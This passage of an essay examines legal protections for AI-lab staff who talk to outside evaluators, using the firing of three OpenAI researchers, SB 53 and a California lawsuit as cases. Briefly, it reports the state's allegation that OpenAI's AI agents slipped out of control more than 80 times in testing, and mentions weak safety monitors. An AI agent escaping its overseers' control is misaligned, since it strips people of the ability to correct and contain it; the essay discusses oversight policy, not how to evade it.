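As far as is publicly known, none of the three has brought a legal claim. If they did, Korbak and Balesni would have a good argument that they were covered employees, and Wang's position would depend on what her job involved. But California's SB 53 doesn't protect what an employee tells METR, because METR isn't a public authority or a manager. This gap matters because developers are inviting outside evaluators into their offices, and staff can best explain to them how the systems work. The law also doesn't protect the evaluators themselves from retaliation.

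The three would have a stronger case if they had raised a catastrophic danger or a legal violation with their managers before OpenAI fired them. They would then need evidence that raising it contributed to the firings, and OpenAI would have to prove that it would have fired them anyway for mishandling information.

A company may discover a real breach and punish it harshly because the employee has been inconvenient. Woo and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* that in 2024 OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher, and Pavel Izmailov, who worked on reasoning, for allegedly leaking information. Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, relays Aschenbrenner's account in a post. According to that account, the main official reason was a document Aschenbrenner had shared with outside researchers six months earlier. But he says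 OpenAI also told him that it was firing him, rather than giving him a warning, because of a memo he had written about security.

Mowshowitz found no denial of this, but it is one man's account of a private conversation. If a court believed it, and if the memo counted as a protected report, the remark would be the kind of evidence that SB 53 requires an employee to produce. OpenAI would then have to prove that it would have fired him for the shared document alone. SB 53 did not exist in 2024, however, and nobody has published a comparable remark about the memo or letter of anyone fired in 2026.

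An outsider judging the October firings would want to know how OpenAI treated other people who broke the same rules. Retaliation would look less likely if it had fired a product manager for a similar lapse, but the three employees would have a much stronger complaint if it had given her a warning instead. The timing is weak evidence either way. They lost their jobs about a month after METR published its report on the break-in, which could reflect anger at the report or simply the time it took to investigate how they had handled information.

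California sued OpenAI in November over the danger the company's AI agents pose to the public, not on the researchers' behalf. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on unfair competition and public nuisance law. The state alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. It also says the company admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

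OpenAI disputes that it has been careless with safety, and no court has yet tested the state's claims. But the complaint illustrates why a government may need insiders. California's older statute protects any employee who gives information to a public investigation if she reasonably believes it discloses a violation of law. An OpenAI product engineer who knows about one of those 80 incidents might therefore be able to help the state safely, if she can connect what she knows to an alleged violation. A contractor with the same knowledge would be taking a much bigger risk.

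### Why colleagues may fall silent either way

The three warned that their firing had made former colleagues afraid to speak. They have an interest in that claim, and no published survey has tested it. But a colleague could reasonably become more cautious without deciding who is right about the firing.

A researcher at OpenAI with $2 million in unvested shares might wonder whether to tell METR about a weak monitor. Suppose she thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the company fired the three for their dealings with METR, and that if it did, she would have a 10 percent chance of losing her job for telling METR. Her expected loss from that possibility would be $40,000 in shares (0.2 × 0.1 × $2 million).

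She thinks it 80 percent likely that the three really did break a rule about information, which would reassure her more if she knew which rule it was. If she puts her chance of accidentally breaking it and being fired at 2 percent, that adds another $32,000 to her expected loss (0.8 × 0.02 × $2 million). Nearly half of the total comes from the possibility that OpenAI is telling the truth. She can avoid both risks by not talking to METR.

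OpenAI could reduce the second risk without revealing anything about the three. It could give staff written examples of what they may send to an outside evaluator and what they must remove first, and name someone to ask when they aren't sure. It could also promise not to discipline anyone for following that advice. The first risk is harder for the company to remove by itself, because another denial won't persuade staff who suspect retaliation. A lawyer whom both sides accept could examine the evidence in confidence and report only whether it supported the firings and whether OpenAI had treated similar breaches the same way.
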